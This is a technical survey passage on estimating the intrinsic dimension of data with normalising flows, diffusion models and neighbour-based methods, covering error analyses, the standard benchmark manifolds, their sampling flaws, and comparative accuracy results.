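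LIDL obtains the densities from normalising flows. A flow is an invertible network that turns samples from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, into samples that resemble the data. To find the density at a point, one runs the network backwards, looks up the Gaussian density there, and corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space. The method has four steps:

1. Choose several small values of s and make a noisy copy of the data set for each.
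2. Train a separate flow on each copy.
3. Compute the log density of the chosen data point under each flow.
4. Fit a straight line to these values against log s, and add D to its slope.

An error that shifts all the log densities equally doesn't change LIDL's estimate, because the slope stays the same. When Tempczyk and colleagues used exact densities instead of flows, the mean error was below 0.0001 on a Swiss roll, a helix and Gaussians of up to 4,000 dimensions. With trained flows, the estimates for most of the large cubes and Gaussians were within 5% of the true dimension. On the Swiss roll, the helix and a seven-dimensional sphere, the relative error was below 6%, while lPCA and ESS stayed below 1%. Most of LIDL's error on these shapes therefore came from the flows.

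### FLIPD: one diffusion model

LIDL needs a new network for every noise level, whereas a diffusion model uses a single network that learns to remove noise of many different widths. The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. In training, the network learns an approximation to the score, which is the gradient of log ρ_s. The score is a vector with D components that points in the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. At a noisy point z, it equals (m − z)/s², where m is the average of the clean points that could have produced z. Since m is also the best estimate of the clean point, knowing the score is equivalent to knowing how best to remove the noise.

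Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a way to compute LIDL's slope directly from the score. They used the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as particles diffuse. For plain Gaussian noise it reads ∂ρ/∂s = sΔρ, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in all D coordinates. Multiplying both sides by s/ρ turns the left side into the slope of log ρ against log s. The right side becomes s²Δρ/ρ, which one can write in terms of the score g:

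$$\text{FLIPD}(x)=D+s^2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}+\|g\|^2\right)$$

A flat manifold with evenly spread data shows why this works. At a distance y from the manifold in a normal (perpendicular) direction, the log density is −y²/2s² plus a constant. The score in that direction is −y/s² and its derivative is −1/s², so each normal direction contributes −1 to the formula. Directions along the manifold contribute nothing, and the score is zero on the manifold. With 100 coordinates and 90 normal directions, the result is again 100 − 90 = 10.

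Computing all the derivatives exactly takes about D passes through the network, but a few random probe vectors approximate their sum well. Kamkari and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers.

The user still has to choose the noise level s. The score is numerically unstable at very low noise, and the estimate misses directions in which the manifold is narrow at high noise. Kamkari and colleagues computed the estimate at 50 noise levels and picked the knee, where the curve flattens out. On the surface of a doughnut with a ring radius of 10 and a tube radius of 1, the curve had one knee at two dimensions and another, at higher noise, at one.

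Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD converges to the right dimension on flat manifolds. Leung and colleagues extended the proof to smooth curved manifolds and to unions of manifolds with gaps between them, provided the network has learned the score perfectly.

### Counting the normal directions

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses the direction of the score instead. Adding a little noise to a data point moves it partly along the manifold and partly off it. From there, the score points almost straight back to the nearest point on the manifold, because the density changes much faster perpendicular to the manifold than along it. The paper proves that the angle between the score and the direction to that nearest point goes to zero as the noise shrinks.

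Their method adds noise to the same data point 4D times and computes the score vector at each resulting position. These vectors span the D − d normal directions and barely extend along the manifold. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives a singular value for each, which measures how far the vectors extend in that direction. The method finds the largest drop between consecutive singular values and estimates d by subtracting the number of values before the drop from D. For a 10-dimensional manifold in 100 coordinates, it uses 400 score vectors, and the drop should come after the 90th value.

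This resembles lPCA, except that it counts the directions in which the data does not extend. It also isn't limited by the number of neighbours in the data, since one can make as many noisy copies of a point as needed. For a 50-dimensional sphere in 100 coordinates, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated a dimension of 51, while the MLE with five neighbours gave 35.5. For artificial images of blurred blobs with 100 adjustable parameters, they estimated 98, compared with 39.7 for the MLE and 18 for lPCA.

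Later tests were much less favourable. Kamkari and colleagues found that the method, with its recommended settings, consistently returned almost the full ambient dimension, though a better choice of noise level helped. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) reports that the method had a mean error of 2,171 on a 900-dimensional manifold in 3,072 coordinates. It therefore returned 3,071 and detected only one of the 2,172 normal directions. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses a variant that pools score vectors from a range of noise levels and looks for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. Measured as a difference, a drop from 100 to 80 is larger than a drop from 10 to 0.1, but measured as a ratio it is much smaller.

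### Errors that remain with a perfect model

Adding noise of width s has the same effect as letting every data point diffuse for a time s². Mathematicians call this random motion a Wiener process. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, used it to calculate what LIDL and FLIPD return when the density model is perfect but s is not tiny. On a flat manifold, the estimate is

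$$\hat d(x)=d+s^2\,\frac{\Delta\psi_s(x)}{\psi_s(x)}$$

where ψ_s is the density along the manifold after smoothing by the noise, and Δ now adds up second derivatives along the manifold only. The error is zero where the density is constant or changes at a steady rate. As with the neighbour methods, the estimate is too low at a peak and too high in a sparse gap or a thin tail.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and noise of width 0.1, the formula gives 0.99 at the centre and 1.08 three standard deviations away. These errors almost cancel when averaged over the whole distribution, leaving the estimate 0.01% too low, but the shortfall rises to 25% if the noise is as wide as the Gaussian. When a Gaussian has a different standard deviation σᵢ in each direction, each direction contributes σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + s²) to the estimate at the centre, where s is the width of the noise.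 A direction ten times as wide as the noise contributes 0.99, and one a tenth as wide contributes 0.01.

The estimate is too low near edges. For data spread evenly over an interval, it falls from 1 to about 0.7 at a distance of 0.84s from either end, however small s is. In a cube, the errors from the coordinates add up. Averaging the formula over a cube with sides of length 1 gives a shortfall of about 0.95·s·d, which for s = 0.01 is about 1% of the true dimension whether d is 10 or 1,000. This relative error does not grow with dimension, as it does in neighbour methods, because the user can keep s fixed.

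Noise that is too wide can also merge separate parts of the data. For two long parallel lines, the estimate rises from 1 to 1.56 when s is about 0.63 of the gap between them, then falls back towards 1 as s grows and the lines blur into one. The formula leaves out curvature, but Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026) proved in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* that on smooth, closed manifolds the combined error from curvature and uneven density shrinks at least as fast as s².

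Making s as small as possible is no solution, as Tempczyk and colleagues (2025) point out. At widths far below one grey level, stored images are only isolated points. Training is also too imprecise to resolve tiny changes in density. Measurement noise sets another limit. If it gives the data a thickness w in every normal direction, the estimate is at least

$$d+(D-d)\,\frac{w^2}{w^2+s^2}$$

according to a bound that Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, derived for FLIPD and for an estimator of their own. The 2022 LIDL paper recommends making s at least ten times w. Each normal direction then adds only 0.01, but the pictures of the letter R have 4,092 of them, which would raise the estimate from 4 to about 45. Keeping the excess below one dimension would take an s of about 64w, and the surface would still have to look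 flat at that scale.

### What the network adds

One might expect a closer fit to the training data to give better estimates. Seo and colleagues showed what happens if the score fits a finite sample perfectly. FLIPD then becomes a weighted average of squared distances to the data points:

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{\sum_i \|x_i-x\|^2\,e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2/2s^2}}{s^2\sum_i e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2/2s^2}}$$

If many data points lie within s of x, each direction along the manifold contributes about 1 and the result is close to d. But if x is a training point and all the others are many multiples of s away, x gets nearly all the weight and the estimate is zero. This would happen in the 1,000-dimensional cube with s = 0.01. An estimate there is useful only if the network smooths over the gaps in a suitable way rather than fitting the sample exactly.

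Seo and colleagues also proved that, over a range of noise widths s, no method based on n data points can guarantee a mean squared error below the order of 1/(n·s^d) for all smooth densities. Halving s cuts the bias to about a quarter but multiplies this sampling error by 2^d, or about 1,000 in ten dimensions. Generative models therefore don't remove the curse of dimensionality in general. They can do better on particular data if their smoothing suits those data, so accuracy on cubes and Gaussians is limited evidence of accuracy on photographs.

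The smoothing depends on the architecture. On a 32-dimensional torus in 128 coordinates, Yeats and colleagues found that, at the same noise level, FLIPD was off by an average of 3.3 dimensions with a transformer and 30.5 with a fully connected network. Kamkari and colleagues could no longer find usable knees for images after switching from a fully connected network to a U-Net, the convolutional design common in image generators.

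Small errors in the score also add up, because FLIPD sums over all D directions. If a network learns a contribution of −0.99 instead of −1 in each of 3,000 normal directions, the estimate is 30 too high. Osada's estimator, LHSD, counts directions. It uses the matrix of second derivatives of −log ρ_s, whose eigenvalues are near zero along the manifold and near 1/s² across it. A smooth filter gives small eigenvalues a weight close to one and large ones a weight close to zero, and the estimate is the sum of the weights. A 1% error in a large eigenvalue then barely changes the estimate, as long as the filter's cutoff falls between the two groups. On a mixture of nonlinear manifolds of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in 3,072 coordinates, the mean error was 5.2 for LHSD and 1,241 for FLIPD. On a flat 900-dimensional manifold in the same space, FLIPD was slightly better, with an error of 7.8 against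 11.5 for LHSD.

Yeats and colleagues estimate dimension without derivatives. Their estimator adds noise to a data point, has the diffusion model predict that noise in units of s, and measures the squared error. Noise across the manifold adds little error, because it moves the point off the surface and is easy to recognise. If the manifold is evenly filled, noise along it is undetectable, because the result looks like another noisy data point. The best prediction is then zero, and the expected squared error is 1 per direction, or d in total. On spheres with half as many dimensions as coordinates, the estimator remained accurate at 512 dimensions, where FLIPD was not and ESS was off by about 90. In theory, an imperfect network can only raise the average error on new data, which would make the estimate too high. On memorised training points, however, a network can recover the noise in every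 direction, and the estimate falls towards zero.

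## How is an estimator tested on synthetic manifolds?

Researchers generate data of known dimension by feeding random values into a formula that turns d numbers into D coordinates. If the formula is smooth and the d numbers can be recovered from the coordinates, the points lie on a d-dimensional surface, and an estimator should return d. Most published comparisons use the same two dozen formulas, so their details affect which estimators look accurate.

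### The standard set

Hein and Audibert (2005), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, made their own test data because the existing data sets had little curvature. They used spheres, Gaussian distributions, a strip twisted ten times and a 12-dimensional manifold in 72 coordinates. They also compared a curve that runs once around a circle while oscillating up and down 150 times with points scattered over a smooth band around the same circle. Their estimator returned the curve's correct dimension, one, in 15 of 90 trials with 400 points and in 86 of 90 with 600 points. It returned the band's correct dimension, two, in every trial. They concluded that one cannot distinguish a very curved manifold from a noisy one using a small sample.

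Their generator produced 13 kinds of manifold. In 2012, the designers of the MiND family of estimators added two nonlinear manifolds, of 18 and 24 dimensions. A 2015 survey kept the dimensions of those two manifolds but changed their formulas. It also included a 70-dimensional cube, three paraboloids and a manifold with very uneven density called Mbeta. The survey left out the 12-dimensional manifold from 2005 because recent estimators had badly overestimated its dimension, and this omission makes the estimators look more accurate.

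The set now comes with scikit-dimension, a Python package of dimension estimators. The package's reference page, *skdim.datasets.BenchmarkManifolds*, credits Hein and Campadelli. The package restored the 12-dimensional manifold and added a coil and an S-shaped sheet, bringing the total to 24. The table below shows representative members, with d and D taken from scikit-dimension's *Example usage*. The last column, derived from the formulas, gives the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

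| Member | Shape | d | D | Dimensions spanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| M10a–d | Cubes | 10, 17, 24, 70 | 11, 18, 25, 71 | 11, 18, 25, 71 |
| M12 | Gaussian | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| M7 | Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| M11 | Möbius band | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| M13b | Spiral | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| M4, M6, M8 | Nonlinear, from one formula | 4, 6, 12 | 8, 36, 72 | 8, 12, 24 |
| Mn1, Mn2 | Nonlinear, high dimension | 18, 24 | 72, 96 | 36, 48 |
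| Mbeta | Nonlinear, uneven density | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Mp3 | Paraboloid, nonlinearly embedded | 9 | 30 | 29 |

Papers sometimes describe manifolds differently from how scikit-dimension generates them. Binnie and colleagues list 24 coordinates for the 24-dimensional cube and 72 for the 70-dimensional cube, but the package's *Source code for skdim.datasets* (2020) generates 25 and 71.

The 2015 survey and the package generate different data for Mbeta. Ten random numbers between 0 and 1 each set a position along a separate plane curve. The survey drew these numbers from a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 10, which has a mean of 0.05. The package swaps the parameters, which gives a mean of 0.95. Each curve is straight at 0 but has a radius of curvature of about 0.2 at 1, so estimates on the two versions are not comparable.

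### Drawing the sample

After choosing a manifold and its embedding, one draws points from the intended density, which is usually uniform. To sample a d-dimensional sphere uniformly, one draws d + 1 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides each by the length of the vector they form. Every direction is equally likely because the joint density of the numbers depends only on that length.

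For other shapes, uniform inputs rarely give uniform points, because the formula stretches some regions more than others. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux correct for this with a volume factor. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the D coordinates with respect to the d inputs u, a small region around u grows by the factor

$$J(u)=\sqrt{\det\left(A^{\top}A\right)}$$

To get a uniform sample by rejection sampling, one draws u at random, keeps it with probability J(u) divided by the largest value of J, and repeats until there are enough points. For a non-uniform target density f, one replaces J with f·J.

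The package's Swiss roll has coordinates (t cos t, p, t sin t), with t between 1.5π and 4.5π. Its volume factor is √(1 + t²), which rises from 4.8 at the inner end to 14.2 at the outer end. Rejection sampling would therefore keep 34% of the draws at the inner end and all at the outer end. The benchmark version omits this step, so its points are about three times as dense at the inner end as at the outer end. A different Swiss roll function in the same package includes the correction. On the two-dimensional helix, a sheet that winds around an axis like a spiral staircase, the same omission makes the points about 63 times as dense at the axis as at the rim.

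Without the correction, errors from uneven density mix with errors from curvature, and the two may even cancel. The 12-dimensional manifold from 2005 has most of its points near the origin, which lowers estimates, while its curvature raises them. Hein and Audibert suspected this was why they got fairly good results from only 800 points. A correct estimate on such a manifold is weak evidence that a method can handle either problem.

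### Running the test and scoring it

Next, one chooses the number of points N and the neighbourhood size k, which together determine how far each neighbourhood extends. The package's default is 2,500 points without noise. The spiral, for example, makes five turns of radius 100, with a gap of 6.3 between neighbouring turns. With 2,500 points, an average of ten other points on the same turn lie within 6.3 of any point away from the ends. At k = 5, the neighbourhood usually lies along a nearly straight line, but at k = 20 it also includes points from the turns above and below.

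Researchers then repeat the test on fresh samples, because a single sample may be unusual. Binnie and colleagues used 20 samples for each manifold, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux used 100. For each sample, a local method combines its estimates at the individual points into one number. The difference between the average of these numbers and the true dimension shows the bias, and their standard deviation shows how much the estimates vary between samples.

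The relative error on one manifold is the average estimate divided by the true dimension, minus one. The mean percentage error summarises the absolute values over M manifolds:

$$\text{MPE}=\frac{100}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\hat d_j}{d_j}-1\right|$$

Suppose an estimator averages 9 on the 10-dimensional sphere, 2.1 on the Swiss roll, 42 on the 70-dimensional cube and 1.2 on the spiral. Its relative errors are −10%, +5%, −40% and +20%, and its mean percentage error, which averages their absolute values, is 18.75%. Averaging the signed errors would give −6.25%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors can also cancel across repeated samples. Estimates of 5 and 15 on the 10-dimensional sphere average to exactly 10, so a test has to report the standard deviation as well.

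The mean percentage error penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. An estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but returning 13 for the one-dimensional spiral is an error of 1,200%. In a test on all 24 manifolds, that one mistake adds 50 percentage points to the score.

Hein and Audibert instead counted how often each method returned exactly the right whole number. On the nine-dimensional sphere with 600 points, their estimator did so in 30 of 90 trials. Most of the wrong estimates were 8. If all of them were, the average estimate would be 8.3, a relative error of −7%. An error of one is a smaller fraction of the dimension when the dimension is high, so counting exact hits is stricter in high dimensions than in low ones.

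### Choices that can change the ranking

Most estimators have settings, such as k or a threshold, and their scores depend on how these are chosen. A tester can run every method with its default settings, which shows what an ordinary user would get but may penalise a good method for its poor defaults. The tester can instead choose the best settings for each manifold to see what a method could achieve, but this requires knowing the true dimension. In the earlier lPCA example, a tester who knew that the dimension was three could pick a rule that gave three.

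Binnie and colleagues report results with the best settings for each manifold and with one set of shared settings that works well on most of the manifolds. They count a large gap between the two results against an estimator. The shared settings give a fairer test, but choosing them still requires knowing the true dimensions of the test manifolds, so they may not suit other data.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux choose k without using the true dimension, so a user could do the same with real data. They run the estimator at a series of values of k and look for the three consecutive values whose estimates differ least. If no stretch is clearly more stable than the rest, they average the estimates over the whole series. But stable estimates can be wrong, as the MLE's estimates were on the set of rotations.

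Rounding also affects comparisons between estimators, favouring those that round, mainly in low dimensions. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation via Ritz Values* (Özçoban, Manguoğlu and Yetkin, 2025) describes two versions of MiND that maximise the same likelihood, one over whole numbers and the other over all real numbers up to D. If the likelihood on a curve peaks at 1.2, the real-valued version has an error of 20%, while the whole-number version will probably return 1 and have no error. On a 70-dimensional manifold, rounding changes the relative error by at most 0.7 percentage points.

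For local methods, the type of average can matter as much as the formula. In tests by Binnie and colleagues with small neighbourhoods, the MLE did better with the harmonic mean and ESS with the arithmetic mean. The median is unstable for methods that return a whole number at each point. If 51% of the points give 6 and 49% give 7, the median is 6. If 2% of the points then switch from 6 to 7, the median jumps to 7, while the mean only moves from 6.49 to 6.51.

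### Weaknesses of the set

Eleven of the 24 manifolds have a codimension of 0 or 1, so a method that ignores the data and returns the number of coordinates is off by at most one dimension on them. These eleven include five of the seven manifolds with more than 12 dimensions. On those five, the method's mean percentage error is only 2.3%, which would look excellent in a table of high-dimensional results. Its failure is clear only when the other manifolds are included, since its error on the full set is 189%.

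Low codimension also hides overestimation. DANCo and MiND only consider dimensions up to the ambient dimension D, and lPCA cannot return more than D. On the 70-dimensional cube, the largest estimate they can return is therefore 71. TwoNN has no such limit, so the same test can reveal large overestimates by TwoNN but not by the other three.

Another problem is that each cube in the package is the surface of a cube with one more dimension, so the 70-dimensional one consists of 142 flat faces. With a sample of 2,500 points, each face has only about 18. Nearly all of a point's nearest neighbours are then on other faces, and the neighbourhood looks much more like part of a solid 71-dimensional cube than part of a flat face. The sample therefore contains little information to distinguish 70 dimensions from 71.

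The high codimensions in the table come partly from coordinates that are always zero or repeated. Ten of the spiral's 13 coordinates are always zero. M6 and M8 contain the same block of coordinates three times, and Mbeta, Mn1 and Mn2 contain theirs twice. Repeating a block three times multiplies every distance by √3 but leaves all distance ratios and angles unchanged, so it makes the problem no harder for most estimators. Mn2 has a codimension of 72, but its data spans only 48 dimensions, 24 more than its true dimension. This gap is the largest in the set, while for photographs the gap is in the thousands.

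Adding coordinates makes a test harder only if the manifold bends into them. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed many of their test manifolds in 2d coordinates to make them harder. But when they placed a five-dimensional sphere in 6 to 50 coordinates without noise, the estimates from all eight of their methods stayed the same.

The shapes are also too similar. Binnie and colleagues describe every member as a smoothly deformed sphere or cube, although the band is an exception because it forms a ring with a hole. The band has ten half-twists, an even number, so it has two sides and is not a true Möbius band. The similarity may favour DANCo, because spheres, cubes and flat pieces resemble the evenly filled balls it uses for calibration.

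Binnie and colleagues suggest adding the rotations of n-dimensional space, written as n-by-n matrices. These form a manifold of dimension n(n − 1)/2 that has no edge, looks the same around every point and does not fit into a smaller flat space. For n = 4, that gives 6 dimensions in 16 coordinates. Koulakis and Seibold object more broadly that manifolds defined by formulas have limited applicability, and they build test sets from images instead in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026).

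## How accurate are estimators on the standard manifolds?

Most estimators are accurate on smooth manifolds of two or three dimensions, but many greatly underestimate the dimension when it is twenty or more. Three recent comparisons found this pattern with different designs. Huang and colleagues ran ten estimators on all 24 standard manifolds, using 20 samples of 2,500 points from each. Binnie and colleagues ran thirteen on the same manifolds at four sample sizes from 625 to 5,000, and tried a range of settings for each estimator. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux built 18 manifolds with 1 to 20 dimensions, and drew 100 samples of 500 points and 100 of 2,000 from each. They tested eight estimators and chose settings that gave stable estimates.

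### Scores on the 24 manifolds

The table gives average estimates from the test by Huang and colleagues. M8 is a strongly bent manifold and Mbeta has very uneven density.

| Manifold | True dimension | MLE | TwoNN | CorrInt | DANCo | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Cube | 10 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Cube | 17 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
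| Gaussian | 20 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Cube | 24 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Cube | 70 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| M8 | 12 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Mbeta | 10 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Over the whole set, DANCo had the lowest mean percentage error, at 6.3%. TwoNN followed with 11.1%, then MLE with 18.8%, ESS with 20.2% and CorrInt with 38.2%. Many individual errors were larger than these averages. TwoNN missed the true dimension by more than 10% in 44% of samples, and DANCo did so in 14%.

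A few manifolds account for much of each score. CorrInt estimated the dimension of the one-dimensional spiral as 4.6, probably because it counted points on neighbouring turns. This error raises its score by 15 percentage points, from about 24%. ESS was almost exact on the cubes but gave 2.0 for the spiral and 1.6 for a one-dimensional helix, so it ranks below MLE even though it is far more accurate in high dimensions. More than half of DANCo's total error comes from M8 and Mbeta. Binnie and colleagues also found that no estimator was consistently accurate on the nonlinear manifolds.

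DANCo gave 71.9 on a 70-dimensional Gaussian in 100 coordinates, where it could have returned anything up to 100. Its success on the 70-dimensional cube is therefore not explained by the fact that it cannot return more than 71 there.

Most of DANCo's advantage comes from calibration, which compares the data with reference samples, rather than from angles. Huang and colleagues tested its two parts separately on the 14 manifolds where both work. Calibrated distances alone had an error of 10.1%, calibrated angles alone 15.9%, and the combination 8.6%. MiND, which fits the same kind of distance ratio without calibration, had an average error of about 21% on these manifolds. Calibration therefore roughly halved the error, and adding angles reduced it by another 1.5 percentage points.

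lPCA came last in this test, with an error of 49.8%, but the figure says little about the local method. It gave three dimensions for the helix, which is a curve, and for the Swiss roll. On M8 it gave 24, the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. Principal component analysis gives these values when applied to the whole sample at once, which is probably what happened here. With neighbourhoods of 80 points and the usual 5% rule, Binnie and colleagues got 1.0 for the helix and 2.0 for the Swiss roll.

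Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also used the 5% rule in small neighbourhoods, and with 2,000 points lPCA had the smallest bias and variance on almost all of their manifolds. With 500 points it was much less reliable on manifolds that bend in many directions, giving an estimate of 5.8 for a three-dimensional manifold in six coordinates. CA-PCA, a newer method that fits a quadratic surface to each neighbourhood, gave better results there. Bending moves some of the variance out of the tangent space, which makes the eigenvalues along the manifold too small. CA-PCA estimates how much variance has moved, adds it back, and then finds the dimension whose ideal eigenvalues best match the corrected ones.

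For 500 points spread evenly over a 20-dimensional sphere, lPCA estimated the dimension as 19.8, DANCo as 20.1 and CA-PCA as 20.7, while TwoNN gave 15.9 and MLE 13.5. The other three methods gave between 12.9 and 14.7. With uneven sampling, all eight methods underestimated the dimension of high-dimensional spheres and balls. For lPCA and CA-PCA, this is probably because a neighbourhood in a sparse region includes a few distant points, which dominate the variance and make the remaining directions look negligible.

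Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux recommend CA-PCA and TwoNN as defaults, and suggest adding DANCo when those two disagree. Binnie and colleagues, who did not test CA-PCA, favour ESS as the standard for comparison. However, ESS was much slower than TwoNN in the test by Huang and colleagues, with a median time per data set of 102 seconds compared with 0.01 seconds.

### Why high dimensions are underestimated

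TwoNN underestimates the dimension of the cubes by 9% in 10 dimensions, 16% in 17, 22% in 24 and 43% in 70. The usual explanations are edges and a lack of data. The results of Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux help to separate the two, because a ball has an edge and a sphere does not. In five dimensions with 500 points, TwoNN gave 4.64 for the ball and 4.90 for the sphere, so removing the edge eliminated most of the shortfall. In 20 dimensions it gave 15.5 for the ball and 15.9 for the sphere, so removing the edge recovered only about 0.4 of the 4.5 missing dimensions.

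The rest is due to a lack of data. If 500 points are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.9 away, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A neighbourhood of that size is not close to flat, so the number of points within distance r no longer grows as r^20, as it does when r is small. At r = 0.9 it grows roughly as r^16, which agrees well with TwoNN's estimate of 15.9. For the growth to reach r^19, the nearest neighbour would have to be about 0.5 away, which would take around 20 million points.

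The two explanations become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. Binnie and colleagues show that the uniform distribution on a ball approaches the uniform distribution on its surface as the dimension grows. A sample from a 20-dimensional ball therefore looks much like a sample from the 19-dimensional sphere that bounds it.

The relative error keeps growing beyond 70 dimensions. In a cube, the squared distance between two random points is a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate, so its spread relative to its mean shrinks as 1/√d. With the number of points fixed, the logarithm of the ratio of a point's distances to its two nearest neighbors shrinks at the same rate. TwoNN's estimate is the inverse of the average of these logarithms, so it eventually grows only as √d. For 2,500 points in a 1,000-dimensional cube, this reasoning gives an estimate of about 200, an error of −80%.

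DANCo's calibration cancels most of this bias on cubes. ESS and lPCA avoid much of it by measuring the directions of a point's neighbours, since even distant neighbours lie in all the directions in which the data extends.

### Why a general correction does not work

How far an estimate falls below the true dimension depends on the shape of the data as well as the dimension itself. In the table above, CorrInt gives 12.7 for both the 17-dimensional cube and the 20-dimensional Gaussian, so no correction based on the estimate alone can be right for both.

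A correction would make CorrInt less accurate on sets of rotations, where its estimates are already good. For example, the rotations of six-dimensional space form a 15-dimensional manifold, which CorrInt estimates correctly. A correction that raised its estimate for the cube from 12.7 to the correct 17 would also raise its estimate for these rotations from 15 to about 20.

Two geometric effects explain why estimates tend to be too low on spheres but not on rotations. The straight line between two points on a bent manifold is shorter than the path along it, so a ball of radius r contains points that are more than r away along the manifold, which makes the number of points in the ball grow faster with r. But a positively curved manifold has less volume within a given distance along it than a flat one, which makes the number grow more slowly. The second effect is stronger on spheres of more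 than two dimensions, and the first is stronger on rotations.

The six-dimensional sphere and the rotations of four-dimensional space, which also form a six-dimensional manifold, show the size of the difference. With the rotations scaled to lie at distance 1 from the origin, like the points of the sphere, the count at r = 0.5 grows as about r^5.8 on the sphere and r^6.1 on the rotations. Neither manifold has an edge, so edges do not affect these exponents.

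DANCo's calibration against evenly filled balls has the same limitation. On M8, which has a true dimension of 12, DANCo estimated 17.3 and TwoNN estimated 13.3.

### How tuning can produce the right answer

With the best settings for each manifold, Binnie and colleagues found that lPCA gave the exact dimensions of M6 (6) and M8 (12) at every sample size. With one set of shared settings and 2,500 points, it gave 12.0 for M6 and 24.0 for M8, twice the true dimensions.

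Much of this flexibility comes from the rule for deciding which eigenvalues are large. The next table shows the average estimate under each rule, with a neighbourhood size of 80 and a sample size of 5,000. The combined rule takes the lower of two counts: the number of eigenvalues before a big drop, and the number needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. The broken-stick rule compares the eigenvalues with the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick.

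| Rule | M6 (true: 6) | M8 (12) | Flat manifold (20) | Swiss roll (2) | Cube (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% of the largest | 11.1 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 54.8 |
| Combined rule | 5.3 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| Largest gap | 9.0 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 55.2 |
| Above the mean | 8.6 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 28.2 |
| Broken stick | 8.1 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Tuning lPCA on M6 and M8 would lead to the combined rule, which reports about 10 dimensions for a flat 20-dimensional manifold. Tuning it on the flat manifold and the Swiss roll would lead to the 5% rule, which gives nearly double the true dimension on M6 and M8. The estimate also depends on the threshold used within a rule. On M6 with 50 neighbours, Binnie and colleagues got the correct dimension from two rules, but only within a narrow range of thresholds.

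The broken-stick rule fails on the flat manifold because evenly spread data has nearly equal eigenvalues, whereas a randomly broken stick has a few long pieces and many short ones. Even the largest eigenvalue is then smaller than the longest piece would be, so the rule classifies the real directions as chance variation.

Tuning by the average can also favor settings whose estimates vary widely between samples. On M4, a four-dimensional manifold, DANCo's best settings with 2,500 points gave an average of 4.0, but the standard deviation between samples was 2.5. The shared settings gave 5.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The average of 4.0 was right because large errors in opposite directions cancelled, so an estimate from a single data set could be far off.

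The most extreme example was the KNN estimator, which resembles the persistent-homology method but adds up the distances from each point to its k nearest neighbours instead of the lengths of the links in a spanning tree. On the 70-dimensional cube with 1,250 points, its estimates under its best settings averaged 65.7, with a standard deviation of 1,209. Under the shared settings, they averaged −313.5.

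Other errors persist whatever the settings. On the 70-dimensional cube with 2,500 points, the MLE gave 41.6 with its best settings and 38.5 with shared ones, so a small gap between the two results does not mean that an estimator is accurate. Binnie and colleagues found that overfitting was common and warn that many estimators may not generalise beyond the manifolds used to test them. They advise users to try several estimators over a range of settings.

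### How much more data helps

More data improves most estimators, but slowly. When Huang and colleagues raised the sample size from 625 to 5,000, DANCo's mean percentage error fell from 14.1% to 5.4%, and TwoNN's from 15.5% to 10.8%. The gains were small where the bias was largest. In the tests by Binnie and colleagues, the MLE's best estimates for the 70-dimensional cube rose from 37.8 with 625 points to 39.8, 41.6 and 43.2 as the sample doubled three times. Even if every further doubling added another 1.6, reaching 70 would take about 17 more doublings, or a sample of about 650 million points.

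This seems to conflict with Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman's theorem that the best estimator's worst-case probability of getting the dimension wrong falls at least exponentially with sample size. If that probability were 50% with 625 points and fell exponentially, it would be 0.4% with 5,000.

The theorem is consistent with these results because it describes the best possible estimator, and the estimators tested here are not that good. Neighbour methods become accurate only when the neighbours are close, and the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Repeating the test on fresh samples of the same size does not remove the resulting bias, because the neighbours are too far away in every sample.

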